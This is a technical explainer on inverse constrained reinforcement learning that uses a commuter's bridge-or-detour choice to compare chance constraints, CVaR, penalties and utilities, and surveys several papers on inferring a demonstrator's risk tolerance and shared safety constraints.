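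Suppose her route has two bridges like the earlier one, each with its own ten-minute detour. There are three states: at the first bridge, at the second bridge, and an accident, which ends the trip and loses her 100 minutes in all. With $\beta = 0.4$ per minute, a crossing lowers her score by 2 points on average and a detour lowers it by 4.

Without a constraint, the value at the second bridge is $\log(e^{-2} + e^{-4}) = -1.873$, and she takes the detour there with probability 11.9%. At the first bridge, crossing leads to the second bridge 95% of the time, so its $Q$ is $-2 + 0.95 \times (-1.873) = -3.779$. The detour always leads there, so its $Q$ is $-4 - 1.873 = -5.873$, and she takes it with probability 11.0%. An unconstrained driver therefore takes both detours on 1.3% of trips.

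### Scoring every candidate in one pass

If the learner sees her take both detours, it looks for the constraint that makes this most probable. It could repeat the whole calculation for each candidate, but McPherson and colleagues found a shortcut. Let $V^0$ be the value under the current constraints and $V^+$ the value after adding a candidate. Their ratio on the exponential scale is

$$F_t(s) = \frac{e^{V^+_t(s)}}{e^{V^0_t(s)}}$$

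It measures how much of the weight in the normalising constant survives the new constraint. The smaller $F$ is at the start of the trip, the more probable the demonstrations become. McPherson and colleagues prove that

$$F_t(s) = \sum_{a \text{ still permitted}} P_0(a \mid s)\; e^{E[\log F_{t+1}(s')]}$$

where $P_0$ is the driver's behaviour before the candidate is added. The learner already has $P_0$, so one backward pass can score all the candidates at once. The computing time grows with the numbers of states and actions at the same rate as in the deterministic method.

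In the example, $F$ is 1 once the trip is over. If the candidate tolerance for accidents is below 0.05, only the detour remains at each bridge, so $F$ is 0.119 at the second bridge and $0.110 \times 0.119 = 0.013$ at the start.

If the candidate forbids only the second crossing, both actions remain available at the first bridge. The crossing contributes $0.890 \times e^{0.95 \log 0.119} = 0.118$ and the detour contributes 0.013, for a total of 0.131.

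| Constraint added | $F$ at second bridge | $F$ at first bridge | Probability of two detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |
| No crossing the first bridge | 1 | 0.110 | 11.9% |
| No crossing the second bridge | 0.119 | 0.131 | 10.0% |
| Accident tolerance below 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.013 | 100% |

A limit on accidents has the higher likelihood because it explains both detours with a single constraint. But if the learner treats "cross a bridge" as one action wherever it occurs, forbidding that action also gives a likelihood of 0.013, so the likelihood is no reason to prefer a limit on accidents to a ban on bridges.

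Dividing by $F$ gives the exact change in probability here because the detours have certain outcomes. For a trip that includes a crossing, the change also depends on how the crossing turns out. Suppose she crosses the first bridge safely and then takes the detour. Forbidding the second crossing makes these choices 8.5 times as probable, although $1/F$ is 7.6. If she had crashed on the first bridge, the factor would have been only 1.01. Over many trips, the logarithms of these factors average $\log(1/F)$, but with few demonstrations the candidate with the lowest $F$ may not have the highest likelihood.

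### Setting the tolerance

When the learner considers adding a dangerous state, it also has to choose a tolerance for it. McPherson and colleagues use the largest probability of entering that state that the demonstrator ever accepted, subject to a floor:

$$\psi(s') = \max\Big\{\max_{(s,a) \text{ demonstrated}} P(s' \mid s,a),\; \Psi(s')\Big\}, \qquad \Psi(s') = \max_{s}\,\min_{a} P(s' \mid s,a)$$

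To compute the floor $\Psi$, the learner finds the safest action in each state from which $s'$ is one step away, then takes the maximum of the resulting probabilities.

Suppose the detour carries an accident probability of 0.001, and even the safest manoeuvre on a steep hill elsewhere in town carries 0.004. A driver who always takes the detour has accepted a risk of only 0.001, but the learner sets her tolerance to 0.004 because a car on the hill would have no permitted action with a tolerance of 0.001. However, the floor accounts for only one dangerous state at a time, so the tolerances for two different dangers could still together rule out every action.

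The rule is based on a corollary that McPherson and colleagues draw from their formula. Lowering a tolerance can only remove actions, so $F$ falls or stays the same. The learner should therefore always choose the lowest tolerance that allows every demonstration.

The three routes from the previous section show the effect. Suppose the accident probability is 0.05 on the bridge, 0.02 on the back lanes and 0.001 on the detour, ignoring the hill and counting the average harm in each route's minutes. A tolerance of 0.03 forbids only the bridge, which gives ten detours in a row a probability of 62%. A tolerance of 0.001 also forbids the lanes, which raises that probability to 100%. The likelihood therefore favours 0.001, although the driver may avoid the lanes only because they are slow. Without the lanes, every tolerance from 0.001 to just below 0.05 would fit equally well, and the learner would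 still choose 0.001.

If the driver never exceeds her tolerance, the largest risk she accepts is a lower bound on it. The estimate rises only when she accepts a larger risk, so another month of detours does not change it. But if she crosses the bridge once while distracted, the learner raises its estimate to 0.05 and never lowers it, because the model allows for careless choices among permitted actions but not for a lapse in obeying the limit.

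This rule works worst for a risk-averse driver. Suppose she has no limit and minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. She takes the detour every morning, and the learner infers a tolerance of 0.001, which is close to a prohibition on accidents. The city then builds a barrier that lowers the accident probability on the bridge to 0.002. The CVaR of crossing is now $0.002/0.2 \times 100 = 1$ minute, so she takes the bridge instead of the ten-minute detour. An agent with the inferred constraint would refuse the bridge however much time it saved.

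A table of earlier methods in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists McPherson and colleagues' method among those that learn hard constraints. This makes sense within a single environment, even though the method has a tolerance, because each tolerance divides the available actions into permitted and forbidden ones, as a prohibition would. The value of the tolerance matters only when the probabilities change.

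### A test with the tolerance fixed

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a simulated agent tried to reach a goal by a short path. The agent could move in eight directions, and each move had a 0.1 chance of slipping in one of the other seven. Given 100 demonstrations, the learner had by its fifth step recovered the true constraints in the area the agent covered. The first three constraints raised the likelihood a great deal and later ones much less. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area covered, while true constraints farther out remained undetected.

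McPherson and colleagues fixed every true and candidate tolerance at 0.25, so their test did not show whether the method can recover an unknown tolerance. A move aimed at a forbidden cell enters it with probability 0.9, and a move aimed elsewhere slips into it with probability about $0.1/7 = 0.014$. Any tolerance between these two figures forbids the same moves, so the exact value could hardly have mattered. Testing the tolerance would require a grid with many intermediate levels of danger and an agent with good reason to accept some of them.

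The demonstrator in the test actually followed a chance constraint. McPherson and colleagues leave to future work whether a risk-sensitive measure or prospect theory would describe human experts better.

### Steps, trips and accidents

It is easy to confuse an inferred tolerance of 0.01 with two other quantities. McPherson and colleagues' figure limits each step, so the danger can build up over a trip, as it did on the bridge with five sections. Over 20 independent steps at 0.01 each, the probability of at least one accident is

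$$1 - 0.99^{20} = 0.18$$

A driver who wanted to keep the risk of a whole 20-step trip within 0.01 could accept a risk of only about 0.0005 on each step. If a learner sees her accept a risk of 0.01 on each of the 20 steps, her limit may be 0.01 per step, or it may be at least 0.18 for the whole trip.

Planning programs differ in the same way, so an engineer cannot simply copy a tolerance from one to another. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets a separate limit at each moment on the probability of hitting any obstacle.

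The number of accidents in the record also differs from the driver's underlying accident rate. If she completes 100 trips without an accident, the learner can be 95% confident only that her rate per trip is below about 0.03, because a rate of 0.03 would produce a clean record about 5% of the time. With a true rate of 0.01, she would have a 37% chance of a clean record. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01, the learner would need 299 trips without an accident, and for 0.001 about 3,000. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017) likewise distinguishes the probability that a decision based on random samples violates a constraint from the confidence with which a finite sample bounds that probability.

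McPherson and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the danger of each action from known transition probabilities instead of counting accidents. One crossing is enough to show that the driver accepted a danger of 0.05, whether or not she crashed. However, the probabilities must be correct, and the driver must have believed them.

A learner cannot estimate an agent's tolerance by counting violations if the runs with violations have been removed. Subramanian and colleagues generate demonstrations for their simulated robots by running a trained agent and keeping only the runs without a violation, so the data contain no violations, however much risk the agent took. This filtering is reasonable if the aim is to learn where the boundary lies.

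### The learner's confidence

Some methods use the term "chance constraint" for something other than the demonstrator's attitude to danger. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021), the demonstrator obeys a strict prohibition in an environment without randomness. The probability in the chance constraint describes how sure the learner is of where the forbidden region lies.

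The method first uses the KKT conditions to find points where a demonstration presses against the hidden boundary, and the direction the boundary faces there. It then fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and a standard deviation at every point. The standard deviation grows with distance from the demonstrations. Finally, a planner looks for a path that satisfies the constraint with probability at least $1-\delta$, such as 0.9.

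This $\delta$ is a tolerance for the learner's uncertainty about where the forbidden region lies, not for accidents. Suppose a robot plans a path that has a 10% chance of entering the region because the learner is unsure of the boundary. Since the region doesn't move, a robot that repeats the path a hundred times will enter it either every time or never. By contrast, a driver who accepts a 10% accident risk on each of a hundred independent trips should expect about ten accidents.

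Chou and colleagues calculate the probability that the whole path is safe. This is generally not the product of the probabilities for each point, because a learner that has misplaced the boundary at one point has probably misplaced it nearby as well. For a path of 20 points, each safe with probability 0.99, the whole path is safe with probability 0.82 if the errors are independent and 0.99 if they always occur together.

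In one experiment, a simulated car had to stay below a certain height on hilly ground, and the learner saw nine demonstrations. When the learner used its best guess of the boundary, it wrongly classified 1.7% of states as safe and 0.4% as unsafe. When it required a margin of two standard deviations, the share wrongly classified as safe fell to 0.07%, but the share wrongly classified as unsafe rose to 65%. A robot using this margin would look extremely averse to danger, although the demonstrator only obeyed a height limit. More demonstrations in other parts of the map would remove much of this caution without changing a demonstrator's real tolerance.

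Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%, and their method looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each trajectory, they imagine the fraction of people who would judge it safe. Since this fraction is unknown, the method models it with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. It then uses a cautious estimate that the true fraction exceeds with the chosen confidence.

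For example, suppose the evidence for a trajectory amounts to nine examples suggesting it is safe and none suggesting otherwise. Starting from a uniform distribution, the average estimate of the fraction is 0.91, but the estimate at 90% confidence is 0.79. With 99 such examples, the estimate at 90% confidence rises to 0.98. The constraint therefore loosens as demonstrations accumulate, and if the resulting policy still earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations.

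In a test with a simulated walking robot and 150 demonstrations, violations and reward both fell as Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence from 30% to 90%. With the confidence fixed at 80%, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations grew from 100 to 300.

They also report that at 70% confidence the violation rate fell below 30% in all but one of their simulated robot tasks, and treat this as agreement with the chosen level. But a confidence of 70% means that the learned constraint should be strict enough in at least 70% of cases, whereas the violation rate is the share of trajectories in which the trained robot breaks the true rule. A robot with a constraint that is slightly too loose might break the rule on every run or on hardly any. Since they trained the method 50 times, they could have tested the confidence level more directly by counting how often the learned constraint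 was at least as strict as the true one. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee a policy without violations and that it assumes infallible experts.

### A risk measure inside the constraint

A driver can also have a risk attitude and a limit at the same time. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume a demonstrator who maximises the average reward but applies a risk measure to the costs:

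$$\text{maximise } E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $c_t$ is the cost at each step and $\epsilon$ is the budget. The demonstrator is again noisily optimal. Separating reward from cost lets an agent be cautious about collisions without being cautious about arriving a few minutes late.

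For an accident that either happens or doesn't, a CVaR constraint is again equivalent to a chance constraint, but the two differ when accidents vary in cost. Suppose one road has a 4% chance of a scrape that costs 1, and another has a 1% chance of a crash that costs 10. A chance constraint of 0.02 on any damage forbids the first road and permits the second. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR is 0.4 for the first road and 1 for the second, so a CVaR budget of 0.5 permits the first and forbids the second.

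Xu and Liu treat the randomness of the environment separately from the learner's lack of data. For the randomness, they estimate the whole distribution of future costs and apply CVaR to it. For the lack of data, they train a generative model that produces additional trajectories resembling those of the expert and the learner.

They compared methods in three grid worlds where a random action replaced the agent's chosen action 1% of the time. Their policies broke the true constraint on 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for the method of Anwar and colleagues, which limits the average cost. The extra trajectories may account for part of this improvement. They also tested the risk measure more directly by giving agents the true constraint instead of having them infer it. In most cases, agents that used CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$ violated the constraint less than agents that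 used the average, but some of the CVaR agents became too cautious to earn much reward.

These results show that CVaR can make a trained agent safer, which is different from showing that the demonstrator used it. The method infers which states and actions are costly, while $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are settings chosen beforehand. If an accident has a cost of $c$, with $c$ above $\epsilon$, and nothing else has a cost, the constraint becomes

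$$p \le \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha}{c}$$

where $p$ is the accident probability. A budget of 0.04 with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $c = 1$ gives a tolerance of 0.01, and so does a budget of 0.01 with no risk aversion. With $\alpha = 1$ and a budget of 0.04, the learner could reach the same tolerance by setting $c = 4$ if its costs had no upper limit. So even a perfect record of which accident risks the driver accepts would identify only the combination $\epsilon\alpha/c$. Separating a strict budget from a risk-averse attitude requires choices between dangers of different severity.

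### Attempts to estimate the tolerance

Later work mostly still infers what the demonstrator avoids while fixing how much of it she accepts. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) infers constraints that hold on average, so individual runs may exceed the budget. Liu and colleagues describe the method as alternating between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as the current cost function and budget allow. It then searches for a new cost function that assigns high costs to the policies found so far while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget.

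When the learner can choose the cost function freely, the budget is largely a choice of units, because doubling both the costs and the budget permits the same policies. The budget is a tolerance only when the costs have a fixed meaning, such as 1 for an accident and 0 for everything else. The 2022 work leaves constraints that hold with a given probability for future research. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still requires the user to set the cost threshold.

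One can also infer a different kind of caution, distrust of the data, from decisions under a chance constraint. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies a power system operator who schedules generators without knowing exactly how much wind or demand to expect. She has past data but does not fully trust them, so she requires the probability of violating the system's limits to stay below $\gamma$ under every distribution close enough to the data. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The largest distance she allows for, called the radius, measures her distrust.

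Li and colleagues infer this radius from the schedule the operator chooses. Because the chance constraint is hard to solve directly, they assume that she replaces it with a stricter limit on CVaR. The observer can then use the KKT conditions to find which radii would make the observed schedule optimal. Li and colleagues prove that a solution exists and is unique, and state the conditions under which it equals the operator's real radius.

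But the observer has to know the operator's tolerance $\gamma$ already, because an operator who allows violations 5% of the time but distrusts her data could make the same schedule as one who trusts the data and allows violations 1% of the time. The observer also needs the same historical data as the operator and a schedule that is exactly optimal.

The limit also has to be binding, meaning that the operator takes all the risk she allows herself. If it is not, several smaller radii fit the same schedule. Li and colleagues choose the largest radius that fits, just as McPherson and colleagues choose the smallest tolerance. Both choices attribute as much caution to the demonstrator as is consistent with the data, but Li and colleagues have a justification for theirs, because the largest radius that fits is the true one if the limit is binding.

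The same assumption would justify McPherson and colleagues' rule, because if the driver always took as much risk as she allowed herself, the largest risk she accepted would be her tolerance. A power operator can adjust a generator in small steps until she reaches her limit, but a driver with three routes has only three levels of risk to choose from, and probably none equals her tolerance. If she does have a tolerance, we can infer from her choices only that it is at least the largest risk she accepted and less than the smallest risk she refused despite a worthwhile saving of time.

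## Choosing situations in which the explanations predict different behaviour

Another month of ordinary mornings would not narrow the range of tolerances that fit the driver's choices, because she would face the same risks every day. More data from one environment gives the learner a better estimate of what she does there, which helps if she sometimes makes mistakes. But if two explanations predict the same behaviour in that environment, each trip is equally probable under both, and no number of trips can favour one over the other. The learner has to see her in a situation where their predictions differ.

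### Risk attitudes that agree in one environment

Lazzati and Metelli show how badly two explanations can disagree elsewhere. They study a risk attitude of a different kind from CVaR. Their demonstrator applies a utility function $U$ to the total reward and maximises the average of the result:

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[U\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)\Big]$$

$U$ rises continuously with the total reward. If $U$ is a straight line, the demonstrator is risk-neutral. If it flattens out as the total grows, each extra point of reward matters less than the one before, so she will accept a lower average for more certainty. If it gets steeper, she seeks risk. The learner knows the rewards but must infer $U$. Each reward is at most 1, and setting $U(0) = 0$ and $U(H) = H$ fixes the scale, where $H$ is the number of steps.

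In one of their examples, which has two steps, an agent chooses between two lotteries over total reward. The first gives 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the second gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The agent chooses the first. A utility function $U$ is consistent with this choice exactly when $U(1) \ge U(0.25) + U(0.75)$, and both of the following functions satisfy this condition.

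| Total reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Utility B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

Now suppose the two-prize lottery instead gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. Its value is $0.3 \times 1.99 = 0.597$ under both utilities. The four-prize lottery is worth 0.505 under A and 0.7475 under B, so an agent with utility A switches to the two-prize lottery and an agent with utility B does not. Both utilities fit behaviour in the old environment perfectly, but they share no optimal policy in the new one. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the same can happen when the rewards change but the transition probabilities do not.

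The ambiguity can cause trouble even if nothing changes. Suppose the demonstrator prefers a certain 0.5 to a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.09 and otherwise nothing. One utility that fits this choice assigns 0.1 to both options. Another assigns 1.099 to the certain reward and 0.099 to the gamble. A program trained with the first utility might take the gamble, since it rates both options equally. If the demonstrator has the second utility, that choice loses 1 point on a scale from 0 to 2.

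More environments can solve the problem. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the learner sees the optimal behaviour for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards, only one utility fits. The proof uses standard gambles, an old technique from decision theory. The demonstrator chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble on a better or a worse one, and the learner varies the probability $q$ of the better outcome until she is indifferent. At that point

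$$U(\text{certain}) = q\,U(\text{better}) + (1-q)\,U(\text{worse})$$

If the learner knows the utilities of the better and worse outcomes, it can calculate the utility of the outcome in between. But no single gamble in this setting can have 0 and $H$ as its outcomes, because both outcomes include the reward for the same first action. Three overlapping gambles solve this by giving three equations for the utilities of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. All other utilities then follow from one gamble each.

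No learner can collect all this behaviour, and the theorem also requires the demonstrator to reveal every tie. An approximation requires far less data. By halving the range of $q$ with each question, the learner can locate one point of indifference to within about 0.001 in ten questions.

The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator has a utility. No utility of this kind can explain how a driver with a chance constraint would answer standard gambles. In one such gamble, the driver chooses between a risk-free detour and a bridge with an adjustable accident probability. A driver with a utility will accept a higher probability if the detour is longer. A driver who has a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.01, and for whom an accident means a loss of 100 minutes, accepts probabilities up to 0.01 and no higher for every detour longer than a minute.

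### What an active constraint hides

When a constraint is binding, the demonstrator's behaviour stops depending on how much she would gain by exceeding the limit, which makes her reward harder to infer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that chooses between two actions, worth 0 and 2. The agent is noisily optimal with $\beta = 1$, so without a constraint it would choose the better action 88% of the time. When a constraint limits that action to 75%, the agent chooses it exactly 75% of the time.

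A learner that ignores the constraint infers from the 3-to-1 odds that the better action is worth $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more than the other. A learner that accounts for the constraint can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1, because the constraint would also limit an agent with a difference of 2, 20 or 200 to choosing the better action 75% of the time.

Without constraints, one can infer the reward of such an agent up to potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing the best policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that each active constraint adds another ambiguity, because the observed behaviour remains optimal when any positive multiple of that constraint's cost is added to the reward.

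This matters as soon as the limits change. They prove that a learner can predict behaviour under every limit, and under all small changes to the transition probabilities, only if it has inferred the reward up to a constant. A single environment with more than one state is never enough to infer this if any reward is possible, but it can be enough if the learner rules out in advance all rewards that could imitate shaping or the constraint's cost.

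The test used a grid of 36 cells. The expert earned reward in two cells and could spend at most 2% of its time in each of two marked areas. The learners were given the expert's exact behaviour, so a shortage of data could not affect the results. Some learners allowed reward only in border cells, which satisfies the condition, and others allowed it in any cell. The table gives the absolute difference between the shares of time the expert and the trained agent spent on each state-action pair, summed over all pairs, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum.

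| Learner | Error with the limits | Error after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, reward on border cells only | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Knows the limits, reward on any cell | below 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the limits, reward on border cells only | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the limits, reward on any cell | 0.009 | 0.28 |

The learner in the last row closely matched the expert in the demonstrated situations, but its error grew thirtyfold when the limits were removed. It had fitted a penalty that happened to be the right size for the original limits.

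### Changing the bridge

The bridge allows the same kind of comparison between all the explanations, using five drivers. The first minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ and considers an accident as bad as losing 100 minutes. The second is risk-neutral with a penalty of 500. The third tolerates an accident probability of up to 0.01 on each trip. The last two each follow a prohibition, one on accidents and the other on using the bridge. As calculated earlier, all five take a 10-minute detour when the accident probability $p$ is 0.05. The table shows what each driver does when the situation changes.

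| Situation | CVaR | Penalty | Chance constraint | Accidents forbidden | Bridge forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: $p = 0.05$, detour 10 | detour | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| Detour 40 | bridge | bridge | detour | detour | detour |
| $p = 0.005$ | bridge | bridge | bridge | detour | detour |
| $p = 0.005$, detour 1 | detour | detour | bridge | detour | detour |
| Loss and penalty cut tenfold | bridge | bridge | detour | detour | detour |
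| $p = 0.5$, detour 150 | bridge | detour | detour | detour | detour |
| $p = 0$ | bridge | bridge | bridge | bridge | detour |

When the detour takes 40 minutes, the CVaR and penalty drivers cross the bridge, because they still treat crossing as equivalent to 25 minutes. The other three refuse, because the bridge has not changed.

If a barrier lowers the accident probability to 0.005, crossing counts as a loss of $0.005/0.2 \times 100 = 2.5$ minutes under CVaR and $0.005 \times 500 = 2.5$ with the penalty. Both are below 10. The risk is now also within the tolerance of 0.01, so the driver with a chance constraint may cross, and she does because her expected loss is only $0.005 \times 100 = 0.5$ minutes. The driver who forbids accidents stays away because an accident is still possible.

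Shortening the detour to 1 minute as well reverses the pattern. The drivers with CVaR and with a penalty count the crossing as 2.5 minutes, so they now take the detour. The driver with a chance constraint still counts it as 0.5 minutes and crosses. She counts any risk within her limit at its average, so she is bolder than a risk-averse driver about small dangers and more timid about larger ones.

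Suppose instead that a lower speed limit makes accidents on the bridge ten times less harmful. CVaR gives $0.25 \times 10 = 2.5$ minutes, and a penalty of 50 gives $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$, so both drivers cross. The chance constraint and the prohibition on accidents depend only on whether an accident happens, so their predictions don't change. Lowering the speed limit therefore separates the same drivers as lengthening the detour, and is useful when the detour can't be lengthened. It assumes that the driver still counts a minor accident as an accident.

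CVaR and the penalty agree on all these changes because they agree for every accident probability up to $\alpha$. Separating them requires a bridge with an accident probability above $\alpha$. At $p = 0.5$, the worst fifth of crossings are all accidents, so CVaR is 100 minutes and a driver who minimises it prefers the bridge to a 150-minute detour. The penalty gives $0.5 \times 500 = 250$ minutes, so a driver who minimises expected cost with the penalty takes the detour. No coherent risk measure exceeds the worst possible cost, which is 100 minutes here. If the driver refuses the bridge, the learner can therefore rule out every coherent risk measure, provided that an accident is no worse for her than losing 100 minutes.

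Finally, if the bridge becomes perfectly safe, a risk-averse driver has no reason to avoid it, and crossing satisfies any limit on the probability of an accident. Only a driver who is prohibited from using the bridge itself still takes the detour.

The table uses one value for each driver's parameter, but a real learner wouldn't know these values. The learner could instead find the break-even detour, the length beyond which the driver prefers to cross, at several accident probabilities.

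| Explanation | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.005$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Penalty | 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
| Chance constraint | 0 | 0.5 | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses |
| Accidents forbidden | 0 | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses |
| Bridge forbidden | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses | never crosses |

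With a penalty, the break-even detour keeps growing in proportion to $p$. Under CVaR, it grows in proportion to $p$ until $p$ reaches $\alpha$, then stays at $L$, the loss from an accident. A learner that finds where the growth stops can infer both $\alpha$ and $L$, which it could not separate while all the accident probabilities were small. With a chance constraint, the break-even detour jumps from a minute or less to infinity when $p$ passes the tolerance.

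A crossing rules out more explanations than a refusal does. If a perfectly consistent driver crosses once at $p = 0.05$, that rules out prohibitions and every tolerance below 0.05. (The next section covers how much one crossing proves if she makes mistakes.) If she refuses the bridge when the detour takes 40 minutes, her penalty may be above 800 instead of the 200 that her ordinary mornings imply. Refusals with longer detours raise this bound, but a high enough penalty would still explain them all, so a learner can never fully confirm a prohibition.

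All these tests also require the driver to know about the change. If she has not heard about the new barrier, her refusal to cross shows only how she judged the bridge without it.

### What happened earlier in the trip

The driver's past can also provide evidence, because only some explanations make it relevant to her next choice. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of someone choosing between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the gamble if they have already earned €1,000 and the €50 if they have earned nothing, even though the options are the same. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot choose differently in the two cases unless the state includes past earnings, but many utility functions naturally produce this difference.

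To see whether people behave like this, the researchers described a five-move game to 15 members of their lab. The game has four levels, which pay €0, €30, €100 and €500 per move to a player who stays put. A player can also give up the payment for a one-in-three chance of climbing a level, or take double the payment with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level. The participants said what they would do at various levels and points in the game, with various earnings so far. For 10 of the 15, the answer depended on past earnings.

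This is good evidence against models in which only the present state matters, although the group was small, the choices were hypothetical, and mentioning earnings in the question may prompt people to consider them. It is weaker evidence for a utility specifically, because a driver who plans her whole trip to minimise the CVaR of its total cost also reacts to the past. Suppose one trip in ten begins with a 100-minute traffic jam, after which she reaches the usual bridge with its 10-minute detour. Her four plans compare as follows at $\alpha = 0.2$.

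| After a jam | Without a jam | CVaR of the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| detour | detour | 60 |
| bridge | detour | 57.5 |
| detour | bridge | 77.5 |
| bridge | bridge | 75 |

Her best plan is to take the detour on normal days and the bridge after a jam. Trips with a jam are among the worst fifth whatever she does next, so on those trips she only needs to choose the route with the lower average, which is the bridge at 5 minutes against 10 for the detour. A loss makes her bolder, whereas in Lazzati and Metelli's example earlier gains make people bolder. The direction of the effect is therefore a clue, but some utilities would produce the same behaviour as CVaR.

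If she calculates her risk step by step instead, the jam makes no difference. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) uses a model of this kind, in which the best policy that depends only on the present state does as well as any policy that uses memory or chance. If past losses change her behaviour, that is therefore evidence against this kind of model. But she could ignore past losses and still be maximising expected utility. With an exponential utility, for example, past earnings multiply the value of every option by the same factor, so they don't affect her choice.

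A limit on the whole trip produces different behaviour, because the driver's choice at a bridge depends on the risk she has already run, even if nothing went wrong. Suppose her route crosses two bridges, each with an accident probability of 0.006. The detour takes 20 minutes at the bridge near her home and 10 minutes at the one near her office. Crossing both gives an accident probability of $1 - 0.994^2$, or about 0.012. With a limit of 0.01 on the whole trip, she crosses the bridge near her home, where she saves more time, and takes the detour at the other. On mornings when she sets out from a friend's house between the two bridges, she crosses the one near her office.

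In both cases she reaches that bridge without delay and has the same road ahead, so the only difference is the risk she has already taken. A driver with a limit of 0.01 on each step crosses in both cases. So do the CVaR driver and the driver with a penalty, for whom the crossing counts as only about 3 minutes. If she crosses when coming from her friend's house but not from home, the natural explanation is therefore a limit on the whole trip.

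Randomising can also help distinguish the explanations. A perfectly consistent driver with a utility, a coherent risk measure or a penalty has no reason to cross on some mornings and not on others unless the two routes are equally good. A driver with a budget for her expected cost crosses as often as the budget allows, which is one morning in five for a budget of 0.01, as calculated earlier.

A noisily optimal driver with the right penalty can cross the bridge as often as a driver with a risk budget, so the learner has to check what the frequency depends on. If the detour lengthens from 10 minutes to 12, the driver with the budget still crosses on 20% of mornings, because the budget allows no more. The driver with the penalty now finds the bridge about 0.6 minutes better than the detour, and at $\beta = 1$ she crosses on about 65% of mornings. If the accident probability falls to 0.025 instead,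 the driver with the budget can cross twice as often, on 40% of mornings, because the budget fixes the product of the crossing frequency and the accident probability.

A steady frequency can have a more ordinary cause. If she crosses only on Fridays, because she has an early meeting, she also crosses on one working day in five. The learner should check whether an unrecorded factor predicts when she crosses.

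### Several tasks under one constraint

Researchers often can't change a bridge, but people do many different tasks under the same rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a friend who makes toast or washes up in your kitchen. You expect them not to break your plates in either case. Their algorithm is given demonstrations of several tasks and the reward for each, and searches for one constraint that all the tasks share.

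The method is a two-player game. One player finds, for each task, a policy that earns as much reward as the current constraint allows. The other looks for the constraint that these policies violate most compared with the experts, considering only constraints that every expert satisfies. The two alternate, with the policies adapting to each new constraint. If there is only one task, the constraint can forbid everything the expert did not do. Adding tasks helps because an expert in one task often goes where the expert in another had no reason to go, which shows that those places are permitted.

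One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The ten tasks began at one of two corners on the left and ended at different cells on the right. When the learner used demonstrations of a single task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value at each point, also failed. The learner recovered the walls approximately when it used all ten tasks together.

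Kim and colleagues show that ten tasks are generally far too few to identify a constraint exactly, because the learner needs as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's grid has 36 cells and four actions, so it would require 144 policies. In each task, the constraint must also reduce the reward the expert can earn, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

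They consider this too demanding and prove a more useful result. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks the learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. After enough tasks, an agent with the learned constraint is on average almost as safe and successful as the experts on new tasks from the same distribution. For the driver, this result would apply to another errand in the same town, but not to a flood that forces a far longer detour than any in the data.

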